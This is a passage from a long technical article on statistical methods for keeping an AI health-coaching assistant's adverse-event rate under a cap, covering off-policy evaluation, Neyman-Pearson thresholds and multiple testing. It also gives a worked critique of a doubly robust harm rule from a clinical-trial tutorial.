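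Finally, one user's action must not affect another user's outcome. A coaching app with shared leaderboards would break this condition if people in intensive mode pushed their friends to overtrain. Randomising whole groups can help, though randomising user by user doesn't. *Optimal multi-action treatment allocation* (Ahrens, Stampi-Bombelli and colleagues, 2024) used cross-fitted doubly robust scores to decide which of three letters encouraging citizenship applications to send to each eligible immigrant in Zurich. The study randomised the letters by building because neighbours might discuss them.

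### When the action is a piece of text

The most literal definition of a language model's action is the whole response. The weight is then the probability that the new model would write that response, divided by the probability that the old model would. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so the weight is the product of the ratios for each token. If the new model is just 5% more likely to choose each token, the weight for a 200-token response is 1.05^200, or about 17,000, and if it is 5% less likely, the weight is about 1/28,000.

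With weights like these, a few responses dominate the average. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 999 responses with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 17,000, it is about 1.1, so the log gives little more information than a single response would. The problem worsens quickly as responses get longer, because the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the number of tokens, according to *VESPO* (2026), another paper on training language models. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares a model's first attempts at competition mathematics problems with its second attempts after feedback. The logarithm of the ratio averaged 0.13 per token but 142 per response, and a logarithm of 142 corresponds to a weight above 10 to the power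 of 61.

Smoothing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, using five model configurations and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Smoothing raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the weighted estimates ranked only 47% of configuration pairs correctly, about as good as guessing. The old model had rarely written the kinds of response typical of the new ones, and weighting can't recover responses that aren't in the log. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated AI judge ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly. The doubly robust version ranked 94.1% correctly, so its weighted correction didn't help.

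New responses are easy to generate, but they can't replace a log of adverse events. A judge can rate a coaching message today, but finding out whether it leads to an injury requires following the user for the next three months.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) keeps the doubly robust structure but replaces the probability ratios. It converts responses into numerical representations of their meaning, then gives more weight to labelled responses that are close to what the new model writes. On Chatbot Arena data, with several small AI judges supplying the predictions, it estimated GPT-4's win rate with an average error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the standard doubly robust method. It assumes that responses with similar meanings have similar prediction errors. This seems reasonable for general quality but less so for harm, because "run 5 km" and "run 15 km" may have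 similar representations even when only the second is harmful. The method also covers only single exchanges.

For harm caps, it is usually better to define the action more coarsely, as a mode, a tool or a style. Landesberg and Narayan think that evaluation from logs may still work for choices between tools. An assistant that chooses each of two modes with a propensity of 0.5 has weights of 2, however long its messages are. The assistant should also make few decisions. If it chose a mode at each of 30 turns, with even odds, a conversation that matched the new policy throughout would have a weight of 2^30, over a billion. Choosing once per user avoids this.

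An estimate for a coarse action such as "intensive mode" is based on what the old model wrote in that mode. If the company puts a new model behind the mode, the logged data come from a different intervention with the same name.

### A health coach with real users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applies these methods to an AI health coach used by seven students, whose wearable data it could read. The data covered 350 turns of conversation, 280 of them rated. At each turn the coach made two coarse choices: whether to search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and whether to answer concisely or in detail. The researchers evaluated each turn separately and did not claim to estimate a policy's long-run value.

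The system hadn't recorded its propensities, so they reconstructed them with cross-fitted models. The predicted probabilities were off by about 5 percentage points on average for style and 16 for tools. With a 16-point error, a model could estimate a true propensity of 0.5 as 0.34, which would raise the weight from 2 to 2.9. They used doubly robust scores for user satisfaction and a form of inverse weighting for an objective score that combined tool success with a small measure of engagement.

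They compared four policies. The one that always used a tool had the highest total score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for the one that never did. Some scores fell despite this average gain. The table shows how scores changed within each type of user when the coach always used a tool instead of never using one. Self-efficacy is a person's confidence in their ability to cope with difficulties.

| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Change in objective score | Change in satisfaction |
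|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Users with low health literacy and high self-efficacy did worse on both measures, and satisfaction fell in three of the four groups. But this evidence is weak. The four groups had only seven people in total, so a subgroup may be one student. The intervals for the two total scores overlap. The average gain depends on how the researchers weighted the parts of the total, and they used different weights for users with high and low literacy. On the unweighted objective score, never using a tool scored higher, 0.328 to 0.229. The outcomes were also ratings and tool successes, not injuries or other health events. The study is good evidence that a team can run this kind of evaluation on a real assistant and should report results by subgroup, but it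 provides little evidence on whether tools harm any particular kind of user.

### Logs in which users choose for themselves

In many products the user picks the model or the mode, which makes hidden confounding likely. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and rates its summaries generously. They show that adjusting for the context, and even for the exact text of the output, doesn't generally remove the bias, because the reader's taste affects both the choice and the rating. A larger log reduces the variance of the estimate but not this bias.

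Jin and Syrgkanis propose combining the log with a small experiment that assigns models at random and with a replay of every candidate model on stored prompts. The replay shows what each model would have written. The experiment shows how users rate a given output when they didn't choose the model. They prove that these two sources are enough to recover each model's average value. The log can then reduce the estimation error, but the comparison is valid without it.

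Their tests used real model outputs, with logs and experiments constructed by resampling. In a summarisation task with 20 models and 2,000 logged records, they measured how much quality users would lose by following each method's recommendations instead of getting the best model for each article. With 20 randomised ratings, the loss was 0.0170 for the experiment alone and 0.0128 for the best method that also used the log. With 200 ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, with a loss of 0.0121 compared with 0.0128.

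The doubly robust correction had mixed results in the same task. It reduced the error in estimates of the models' average values from 0.048 to 0.039 when the prediction model was built from the biased log, but nearly doubled it, from 0.084 to 0.161, when the prediction model was built from the experiment. The 100 randomised ratings were spread over 20 models, so each model's correction uses about five ratings, each with a weight of 20. The noise this adds can easily outweigh the bias the correction removes.

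The proof covers only single exchanges in which the output depends on the recorded input and chance alone. It doesn't cover a coach that adapts to a user's replies over three months, because the user's hidden traits shape the later messages. A company can still randomise the offer of intensive mode and count the injuries, but this takes many more people than comparing summaries does. If 200 users got the mode at random and ten were injured, the 95% interval for the injury rate would run from about 2% to 8%, too wide to show whether the policy meets a 5% cap.

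## Choosing a policy that meets the cap with stated confidence

Suppose the coaching team estimates that a new policy would lead to adverse events in 4.9% of users, and the cap α is 5%. The estimate comes from a sample, so the true rate could easily be 5.5%. The team needs a procedure that rarely approves a policy whose true rate exceeds the cap. The failure probability η limits how often this happens. With η = 0.05, at most 5% of the calibration samples the team might have drawn would lead it to approve such a policy.

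### Why a threshold just under the cap fails

Many policies compute a score for each user and intervene when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reaches more users, but lowering it until the estimated harm rate just reaches the cap can leave the true rate above the cap. When the true rate is exactly 5%, for example, sampling noise puts the estimate below 5% about half the time. Tong and colleagues simulated two classes of cases whose scores followed bell curves two standard deviations apart. In each of 1,000 data sets, they chose the lowest threshold that misclassified no more than 5% of the first class. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Averaging the estimate over five separate parts of the data did no better.

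Choosing among several policies adds a second problem, because a team that picks a policy for its low estimate tends to pick one whose true harm rate is higher than the estimate. Suppose 20 policies all have a true rate of 6%, and each is tested on its own sample of 1,000 users. Any one of them has about a 10% chance of an estimate at or below 5%, but the chance that at least one does is about 88%.

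Fitting a model involves the same kind of selection. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, studied classifiers that combine several biomarkers into one score, with the weights and threshold fitted to the same data. The target was to detect 95% of simulated cancer cases. With 100 cases and 100 healthy controls, classifiers using three biomarkers detected 91.9% of new cases on average, and adding three uninformative biomarkers lowered this to 89.4%. With 500 people in each class, the averages were 94.0% and 93.2%. Huang proves that the shortfall comes from over-optimism, because fitting selects weights that happen to perform well on the training cases.

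Huang's correction estimates this bias by repeatedly splitting the data in half, and it raises average detection to about 94% even in the smallest samples. Even when the average is near the target, many individual classifiers fall below it, so Huang also aimed for 90% detection with probability 0.9. With only a safety margin for sampling noise, 60.5% to 86.1% of runs reached 90% detection, depending on the setting. Adding the correction raised this range to between 83.1% and 92.5%. The method needs no held-out data, which helps when cases are scarce, but its guarantee is only approximate in small samples.

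### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues' own remedy, the umbrella algorithm, works with any scoring model and has an exact guarantee even in small samples. It caps the type I error, the share of users whom the intervention would harm who nevertheless get it. Somebody must first label such users. Nobody can label individual harm directly, but doctors could review a sample of coaching users and identify those for whom intensive mode is unsafe. Call them at-risk users. The procedure is:

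1. Split the labelled at-risk users at random into two halves.
2. Train the scoring model on one half together with the labelled users who are not at risk. A higher score means a stronger case for intensive mode.
3. Score the n at-risk users in the other half and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
4. For each rank k, compute the violation probability v(k) = Σ C(n,j)(1−α)^j α^(n−j), summing over j from k to n. C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j users from n.
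5. Take the smallest k for which v(k) is at most η, and give intensive mode only to users who score above the kth score.

To derive the formula, let t be the score that exactly a share α of all at-risk users exceed. The policy breaks the cap only if its threshold lies below t, which happens only if at least k of the n held-out scores lie below t. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance that at least k do is the binomial sum v(k). The argument holds for any model, so a poor model still meets the cap, but it withholds the mode from more people who would benefit.

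With α = η = 0.05, the algorithm chooses these thresholds:

| Held-out at-risk users | Threshold | At-risk users above it | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest score | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 99th score | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 962nd score | 38 | 3.8% |

With 58 users, no threshold qualifies, because even a threshold at the highest score has a violation probability of 0.95^58, or 5.1%. In general, the number of held-out at-risk users, n, must be at least log η / log(1 − α). A cap of 0.1% with η = 0.05 requires 2,995 of them. If 1% of users are at risk, doctors would have to review about 300,000 people to find that many.

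Even at 5%, the minimum sample can be larger than the data available. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung-cancer data set with only 31 patients in the class that needs protection. Their alternative has no minimum sample size but assumes that the features in both classes follow bell curves of the same shape. Huang tested a later method, built on the same model, that was meant to reach its detection target in 90% of runs. It did so in 77% to 82% of runs when the assumption was true, and in as few as 17% when it was false.

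### Rare and severe harms

For a cap on the rate among all users, a team can run the policy in a trial and count adverse events. If the true rate were α, the chance of no events among n users would be (1 − α)^n. Requiring this to be at most η gives the same minimum as before, except that n now counts everyone in the trial. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying learned control policies, gives the equivalent upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure, 1 − η^(1/n). To support a cap of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the trial needs about 30,000 users if there are no events, about 47,400 if there is one, and about 63,000 if there are two.

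A policy's true harm rate also has to be far below the cap for the policy to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the cap, the chance of seeing no harms among 30,000 users is only 22%. At a tenth of the cap, the chance is 74%.

These figures assume that the event almost never happens under the baseline. If 1 user in 1,000 has the event anyway, and the cap allows 1 extra event per 10,000 users, the team has to compare two randomised groups. It needs about 540,000 users in each, even if both groups turn out to have the same number of events.

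*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. If none of 299 independent prompts produces a harmful answer, that is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts, but a clean result on all of them cuts the odds of a rate of 1 in 1,000, relative to 1 in 2,000, by only about a quarter. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 relative to a rate half as high.

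So a team usually can't certify a strict cap on deaths or hospital admissions by counting them before launch. It could instead cap a more common warning sign, such as reports of chest pain during exercise. Kaur points out that a warning sign supports claims about the severe outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population.

Testers can also search for failures. By Kaur's calculation, one run of a search that finds harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones can provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. Such a search helps show whether a system is unsafe, but it doesn't measure how often users come to harm. For the coaching assistant, the better protection against rare, severe harm is probably a fixed exclusion, such as never offering intensive mode to people who report heart disease, followed by a launch in small stages.

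### Testing several policies at once

A team normally wants to compare many thresholds or policies. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as testing many hypotheses. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that its harm rate exceeds the cap. The p-value is, in the simplest case, the chance of seeing so few events if the rate were exactly α. A small p-value supports approving the policy. With one candidate, 1,000 calibration users, a 5% cap and η = 0.05, the team can approve the policy if it sees at most 38 events.

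The simplest way to allow for several candidates is to divide η by their number. With 20 candidates, each p-value must be at most 0.0025, which allows only 31 events. Alternatively, the team can test the policies in a fixed order from safest to most aggressive, using the full η for each test and stopping at the first failure. Each policy may then have up to 38 events. This is valid because the procedure must approve the first policy over the cap before it can approve any other policy over the cap, and the chance of that first approval is at most η. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses this method for recommendations, starting with small sets and enlarging them until a test fails. The team has to choose the order without looking at the calibration data, and one unlucky failure ends the search.

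With either method, the probability that every approved policy meets the cap is at least 1 − η. The team can therefore use the same data to pick the approved policy with the greatest estimated benefit. If the data come from logs, the team uses the doubly robust estimate and its standard error instead of the count of events. In the earlier example with 10,000 logged users, the standard error was 0.31 percentage points, so the estimate would have to be below about 4.5% to pass a 5% cap.

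Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, apply this kind of testing to an AI system that answers questions about financial reports. A second model scores each answer, and the system either releases it or passes the question to a human expert. The candidate rules differ in the score they require and the number of attempts they allow. Requiring a higher score doesn't always lower the error rate among released answers, so Cho and Sun test every combination, using a refinement of the method that divides η. As they collected more expert evaluations, the share of questions the system could answer alone rose from 2.5% to 24.2%. About 1.2% of released answers were wrong, against a cap of 5%. Simple rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the cap or released at most 1.3% of answers.

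Cho and Sun also prove that the number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between a policy's true error rate and the cap, and that no procedure can avoid this. In the coaching example, with a 5% cap, a policy needs about 2,700 users for an 80% chance of approval if its true error rate is 4%, and about 11,400 if it is 4.5%. A policy exactly at the cap has at most a 5% chance of approval, however large the sample.

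All these guarantees require the team to fix its candidates before it looks at the calibration data. If a policy fails and the team adjusts it to avoid the events in that sample, the sample has become training data, and a second test on it would be over-optimistic. Fresh data solve this problem, but each new test still gives a bad policy another chance to pass. A policy just over the cap, tested 12 times on a fresh sample each time with η = 0.05, has up to a 46% chance of passing at least once. A team that expects to try again should divide η among the planned attempts.

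### Learning a policy under an adverse-event cap

So far the candidate policies already exist. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Policy learning under constraint*, present a method called PLUC that learns them from observational data and then selects one under a cap. Let π(x) be the probability of treating a patient with features x, and let ν1(x) and ν0(x) be the chances of an adverse event with and without treatment. The ideal policy solves:

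maximise E[π(X)τ(X)] subject to E[π(X)(ν1(X) − ν0(X))] ≤ α

The cap limits the extra adverse events that treatment brings compared with the baseline, as a share of all patients. The method assumes that treatment doesn't lower the chance of an event for any kind of patient, so events prevented in one group can't offset events caused in another. It works in three steps, each with its own third of the data:

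1. On the first third, fit models of the main outcome, the adverse event and the propensity.
2. With the second third, learn one policy for each combination of a penalty on adverse events and a rule for turning estimated benefit into a probability of treatment. The method looks for a function that stays close to the estimated benefit while keeping the penalised extra events low, and builds it up by blending in one simple function at a time. It then uses the propensities to correct the models at the solutions found so far, and optimises again.
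3. On the last third, compute an upper 95% limit on each policy's extra events and a lower 95% limit on its average outcome. Discard every policy whose upper limit exceeds the cap, and choose the one with the best lower limit on the outcome. If none is left, treat nobody.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested PLUC on 50 synthetic data sets at each of three sizes (3,000, 6,000 and 18,000 patients), with a cap of 10 extra events per 100 patients. The policies reliably met the cap and came closer to the best achievable policy as the samples grew. The correction in the second step didn't improve every policy, but average outcomes were at least as good with it as without it. A rival method designed for randomised trials failed to converge in 33 of 50 runs in the main scenario and sometimes broke the cap, although it outperformed PLUC in another scenario.

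The paper acknowledges a weakness in the selection step. Each simulation run compared 50 candidate policies, but the 95% confidence limits aren't adjusted for the number of candidates, so the chance of approving a policy over the cap can exceed 5%. The simplest fix is to use 99.9% limits, which would nearly double the safety margin. The simulations can't show whether the problem matters in practice, because even 50 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

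### Letting the rule abstain

When users who would benefit look much like users at risk, a policy that must decide for everyone may be unable to keep both kinds of mistake rare. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) lets the rule abstain in uncertain cases. In the coaching example, users above an upper threshold would get intensive mode, users below a lower threshold would get ordinary answers, and the rule would make no decision about those in between. Separate caps limit the share of wrong decisions among at-risk users who get a decision and among suitable users who get one.

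The method checks every pair of thresholds on the calibration data and keeps the pairs with convincingly few errors in both classes. It then combines them into the rule that decides the most cases. The standard of evidence covers all the pairs together, so the method needs neither a fixed testing order nor a penalty for the number of candidates. Both error rates stay within their caps with probability at least 1 − η if the team fixes the scoring model and the caps before calibration.

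In a simulation with ring-shaped classes and caps of 10%, the method abstained on 20.1% of cases, compared with 77.6% for testing in a fixed order. With simpler bell-shaped classes, the two methods did about equally well. Rava and Gang also used data on 6,172 people in Florida to predict who would reoffend within two years. The method abstained on 35.5% of people with both caps at 30%, 64.0% at 25%, and 95.8% at 20%. These are loose caps, so the high abstention rates mostly reflect how hard it is to predict reoffending from age, past offences and an existing risk score.

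An assistant that abstains still has to respond to the user. It could ask another question, offer a choice of modes or refer the user to a human coach. If it gives ordinary answers, abstention is the same as action 0, and users in the middle group lose any benefit they would have gotten from intensive mode. OpenAI's age-prediction system also has a default for uncertain cases, the restricted mode.

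The two error rates exclude users on whom the rule abstains, so a policy can meet both caps while deciding very few cases. A cap on harm among all users should also count harm to those the assistant refers elsewhere, including harm from a human coach's mistakes. Human review also has to be affordable. With 100,000 users and an abstention rate of 64%, coaches would have to review 64,000 cases.

### When no policy passes

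Most of these methods have a built-in fallback. Learn then Test returns no policy, PLUC treats nobody, Rava and Gang's rule abstains on everyone, and Cho and Sun's system sends every question to an expert. The coaching assistant's equivalent is to keep giving ordinary answers. By definition, this causes no harm relative to the baseline, but people who would benefit from intensive mode don't get it.

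The team then needs to find out whether the policy is too harmful or the sample is too small. If 45 of 1,000 calibration users had an adverse event, the estimate is 4.5% and the upper 95% limit is about 5.7%, so a larger sample might show that the policy meets a 5% cap. If 70 had one, even the lower limit is above 5%. Collecting more calibration data for this policy would then be a waste, and the team should instead look for features that better identify people at risk, or offer the mode to a narrower group. Collecting data also exposes people to the harm, so a new trial should start with the users at lowest risk.

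Tong and colleagues note that anyone with too few labelled cases must raise either α or η. With 40 held-out at-risk users, the umbrella algorithm can support a cap of about 7.2% at η = 0.05, or a cap of 5% at η = 0.13. Either change can be reasonable if the team announces the old and new values, with its reasons, before collecting the test data. Reclassifying mild injuries as harmless, or adding low-risk users to the denominator, also relaxes the requirement, but without changing the published cap.

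## A published harm rule based on doubly robust scores and what it measures

A procedure can also reject every policy because it measures something other than the harm it is meant to limit. In January 2026, Nan Miles Xi, Xin Huang and Lin Wang published a tutorial on choosing treatment policies from clinical trials. Its Neyman-Pearson rule uses cross-fitted doubly robust scores to decide which patients count as harmed. With a cap of 10%, the rule approved no policy in any of their simulated trials or in a real HIV trial. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the data, but algebra shows that the rule would reject almost any treatment, including one that harms nobody.

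### A two-stage workflow for clinical trials

The first stage tests whether the effect of treatment varies between patients. One test compares two models, one in which every patient feature can change the effect and one in which none can. Other tests cover a few features that the researchers named in advance. If no test is significant, the workflow stops and everyone gets the same treatment.

The second stage estimates the average effects τ(x) with a causal forest, a large set of decision trees built to find groups with different effects. The policy then treats every patient whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. The researchers can choose the threshold that gives the best estimated average outcome or apply the harm rule.

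Xi and colleagues want to cap the rate of interventionist harm, in which the policy treats patients whose average effect τ(x) is at or below a margin δ. Because τ(x) is unknown, the rule uses each patient's doubly robust score instead. It counts a patient as harmed if the score is at or below δ and as benefiting if the score is above δ. Among the thresholds that keep the harm rate in treated patients under the cap, the rule picks the one with the highest benefit capture, which is the share of all patients who are treated and counted as benefiting.

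The tutorial tests the workflow on 200 simulated trials in each of three scenarios. Each trial has 2,000 patients, half of them treated, and uses a margin of 3 percentage points. A threshold passes only if the upper confidence limit on its harm rate is at most 10%.

| How much effects vary | Trials that reach the second stage | Average gain from a personalised policy | Thresholds that meet the cap |
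|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8.5% | 0.2 points | None |
| Weakly | 65% | 1.7 points | None |
| Strongly | 100% | 5.6 points | None |

The gain is measured against the better of treating everyone and treating nobody. When no threshold passes, the workflow reports the threshold with the lowest harm rate among those that still capture some benefit. In the tutorial's example of a trial with strong variation, that threshold had a harm rate of 38.9% and a benefit capture of 8.1%, so the policy treated only about 13% of patients.

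The real trial, ACTG 175, compared HIV treatments in the 1990s. Xi and colleagues used 1,578 of its patients to compare zidovudine alone (action 0) with zidovudine plus either didanosine or zalcitabine (action 1). A good outcome was 96 weeks without an event. *Accountable survival contrast-learning for optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, which analyses the same trial, defines an event as a fall of more than 50% in the count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV attacks), the onset of AIDS, or death. In the first stage, Xi and colleagues found clear evidence that effects varied (p = 0.002), but the causal forest ranked patients by benefit only slightly better than chance. With a margin of zero, the harm rate was between 32% and 34% at every threshold.

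Xi and colleagues interpret these failures as "a property of the data and constraint", not a fault in the learning algorithm. They point out that no threshold can meet a 10% cap if more than 10% of treated patients truly don't benefit. For the HIV trial, they conclude that well over 10% of patients don't benefit. This conclusion would follow if the rule measured the share of patients who don't benefit.

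### What a negative score means

The derivation that follows is original and does not come from the tutorial. It assumes that outcomes are 0 or 1 and the margin is zero. The doubly robust score for a treatment effect is

score = μ̂1(X) − μ̂0(X) + A(Y − μ̂1(X))/e − (1 − A)(Y − μ̂0(X))/(1 − e)

where μ̂1 and μ̂0 are the predicted chances of a good outcome with and without the intervention. A user can appear in the data in only four ways. Take the 300 beginners from the coaching example, for whom intensive mode helps 75 and harms 15. Suppose that 80% of them do well with the mode and 60% do well without it, that the models predict this perfectly, and that a trial gives the mode to half of them.

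| Action and outcome | Score | Beginners | Their score | The rule's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive mode, good | (1 − μ̂1)/e + μ̂1 − μ̂0 | 120 | 0.6 | Benefit |
| Intensive mode, bad | −μ̂0 − μ̂1(1 − e)/e | 30 | −1.4 | Harm |
| Ordinary answers, good | μ̂1 − μ̂0 − (1 − μ̂0)/(1 − e) | 90 | −0.6 | Harm |
| Ordinary answers, bad | μ̂1 + μ̂0e/(1 − e) | 60 | 1.4 | Benefit |

The scores add up to 60, the true net gain, so the average of 0.2 is exactly right. But 120 of the 300 scores are negative, so the rule gives a harm rate of 40%. Of those 120 users, 90 never got intensive mode.

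The signs in the table are the same for any predictions strictly between 0 and 1. The second score is clearly negative and the fourth clearly positive. In the first, dividing 1 − μ̂1 by e makes it larger, so the score is more than 1 − μ̂0 and therefore positive. In the third, dividing 1 − μ̂0 by 1 − e makes it larger, so the score is less than μ̂1 − 1 and therefore negative. So a score is negative exactly when a treated user did badly or an untreated user did well. The predictions change only the score's size, so a better model can't correct the label.

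Among users with features x, a share e got the intervention, and 1 − μ1 of those did badly. The other 1 − e got the baseline, and μ0 of those did well. The rule therefore measures

e(1 − μ1) + (1 − e)μ0.

In a trial with equal groups, this is (1 − τ)/2. The reported harm rate is then only a rescaled average effect, and it is 10% or less only if the average effect among the users the policy selects is at least 0.80. A drug that raised the recovery rate from 10% to 90% would just meet a 10% cap. A drug that raised it from 30% to 90% and harmed nobody would have a reported harm rate of 20%.

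The excess comes from users on whom the intervention has no effect. The rule counts every harmed user, whichever action they got, and no helped users. It also counts users who would be unwell either way if they happened to get the intervention, and users who would be well either way if they happened not to get it. Among the beginners, 45 would be unwell either way and 165 would be well either way. Half of these 210 people, plus the 15 who are harmed, make up the 120.

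Researchers in uplift modelling, which predicts whom an advertisement or a treatment will influence, have used the same label with the signs reversed for more than a decade. *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling* (Gutierrez and Gérardy, 2016) credits Jaskowski and Jaroszewicz with proving in 2012 that, when the treatment and control groups are the same size, the average effect is twice the probability of a positive label, minus one. *Class flipping for uplift modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effect estimation* (Rudaś and Jaroszewicz, 2024) describes a positive label as meaning that the effect was positive or neutral, and a negative label as meaning that it was neutral or negative. Uplift researchers train models to predict the label because τ(x) can be calculated from its average, whereas the harm rule treats each negative label as a harmed person.

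### The same treatment in trials of different design

The number the rule computes depends on how many people the trial assigned to each group, but a treatment's harm rate shouldn't. The next table applies the formula to the beginners and to an invented group of regular exercisers, 95% of whom do well with intensive mode and 90% without it.

| Intensive mode : ordinary answers | Beginners (average gain 20 points) | Regular exercisers (average gain 5 points) |
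|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 40% | 47.5% |
| 2:1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 9:1 | 24% | 13.5% |

The average effect is positive in both groups, so at a margin of zero the harm rate that Xi and colleagues aim to limit is 0% in every cell. The allocation changes which group looks safer. The rule favours the beginners in the 1:1 trial and the exercisers, who gain a quarter as much, in the 9:1 trial. When the allocation is lopsided, the number mostly reflects outcomes in the larger trial arm, and most regular exercisers do well whatever the assistant does.

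When the groups are unequal in size, Rudaś and Jaroszewicz give the larger one less weight so that both count equally. The same correction would make the harm rule's output (1 − τ)/2 in every trial, so it would no longer depend on allocation. A 10% cap would still require an average effect of 80 percentage points.

### Checking the published results

The simulations use a margin of 3 points instead of zero. With equal groups, the argument about signs still holds at that margin if a patient's two predicted chances of a good outcome add up to more than 0.03 and less than 1.97. The tutorial's parameters put practically every simulated patient well inside that range. The argument applies to the rule as the text defines it. Xi and colleagues have posted their code, and running it on cases with known effects would show whether it follows that definition.

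In the scenario without variation, treatment multiplies every patient's odds of a good outcome by about 1.5. This raises the chance of a good outcome by 9 percentage points on average, and fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 gains 3 points or less. By the tutorial's definition, treating everyone has a harm rate below 0.1% and easily meets the cap. But the formula gives about 45.5%. Because no patient gains more than 10 points, choosing patients more carefully can't bring the expected figure below 45%. The explanation that too many patients don't benefit therefore can't be right in this scenario.

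In the strong scenario, the treatment effect depends on a biomarker. A policy that treated only the 31% of patients who are more than half a standard deviation above average on it would treat practically nobody with an effect below the margin, yet the rule would give it a harm rate of about 40%. Meeting the cap takes an effect of 80 points, which requires the treatment to multiply the odds of a good outcome by at least 81. Only about 1 patient in 200,000 in this scenario has a high enough biomarker for that, so the cap was unattainable with 2,000 patients in each trial. The published best point also fits the formula, since its harm rate of 38.9% corresponds to an average effect of 22 points, and the parameters imply effects of 21 to 26 points for typical patients between one and two standard deviations above average.

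In ACTG 175, patients had an equal chance of receiving each of the four treatments, so comparing two combination treatments with one single drug gives an e of about two-thirds. The patient counts are consistent with this. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) lists 532 patients on zidovudine alone, which leaves 1,046 of the 1,578 on a combination. The tutorial's ranking results imply an average gain of about 14 percentage points. Combined with the reported harm rate of 33%, this implies that about 87% of patients on a combination and 74% of those on zidovudine alone avoided an event. These two percentages are back-calculated, not published. If they are roughly right, about three-quarters of the patients whom the rule labelled as harmed by the combination never received it.

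The tutorial's other results also conflict with a harm rate of a third. Its lowest threshold was an estimated gain of 6.8 points, and a policy using it treated nearly everyone. So the causal forest predicted a gain well above the margin of zero for almost every patient. Those predictions could be wrong for some groups, but they don't support the claim that far more than 10% of patients fail to benefit. NIAID's *ACTG 175, CPCRA 007 Trial Results Published* (1996), a summary from the US institute that funded the trial, reports that both combinations were better than zidovudine alone at preventing the outcome events, with no major differences in toxicity.

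Xi and colleagues' recommendation to treat everyone the same way still holds, because it also rests on the forest's failure to rank patients and on the estimated average outcomes, which were best when nearly everyone got a combination. Using the harm rule without those checks is dangerous. A team that took the 33% at face value could withhold a treatment that works. If it instead adopted the best available point, it would give the weaker drug to most of the patients who stand to gain from the stronger treatment.

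### Why one score can't label one person

Among the beginners, the scores have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.89, so the noise is more than four times the effect, even with perfect predictions. The noise arises because one of each person's outcomes is never observed, and the score substitutes a heavily weighted correction for it. More data makes the average more precise but leaves each person's score as noisy as before. A larger trial would therefore estimate the 40% more precisely without bringing it closer to the true harm rate.

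The tutorial's checklist of common mistakes warns against this step. Under the heading of validating predictions, it says, "Do not convert surrogates into true labels." It recommends measures based on averages, such as the estimated outcome under a policy. Yet the tutorial's instructions for the harm rule are to compute the harm rate from the individual scores.

Because the rule counts every harmed user, its expected value is an upper bound on the share of users whom the intervention harms individually. If a policy passes a 10% cap under this rule, with a proper allowance for sampling error, individual harm among the people it treats is below 10%. We can infer very little from a failure because the bound is so loose. For the beginners, it is 40%, while the true share is 5% and the worst case consistent with the data, γ(x), is 20%.

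The number doesn't give the same protection against the harm that the tutorial defines. Suppose that 80% of treated patients are certain to recover with a drug and certain not to without it, while the other 20% belong to a group with an average effect of zero. At a margin of zero, the second group counts as harmed, so the true rate is 20%. In a trial with treatment and control groups of equal size, the rule gives 10%. Effects this large are rare, so in practice the rule will nearly always overstate the rate.

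### Averaging first

The remedy is to average the scores within groups of users and compare the averages with the margin. This is standard practice in uplift modelling. Rudaś and Jaroszewicz compare effects only between groups of records, and Gutierrez and Gérardy describe the common method of sorting people by predicted effect and measuring the actual effect in each tenth. Doubly robust scores suit this purpose. *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study how effects vary in clinical trials.

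The size of the groups matters a great deal. If an analyst labels beginners one at a time, 40% appear to be harmed. If the analyst instead divides them at random into groups of 20 and labels each group by its average score, about 16% of groups fall below zero. With groups of 100, about 1% do. A repaired rule for the coaching assistant could work as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, divide users into groups, either by recorded features or by ranges of predicted effect. The prediction model must come from other users' data.
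2. Average the doubly robust scores in each group and compute a lower confidence limit, with an allowance for the number of groups.
3. Count every user in a group as harmed unless that limit is above the margin.
4. For each candidate policy, compute the share of treated users who are in groups that count as harmed. Choose the policy with the greatest estimated benefit among those that meet the cap.

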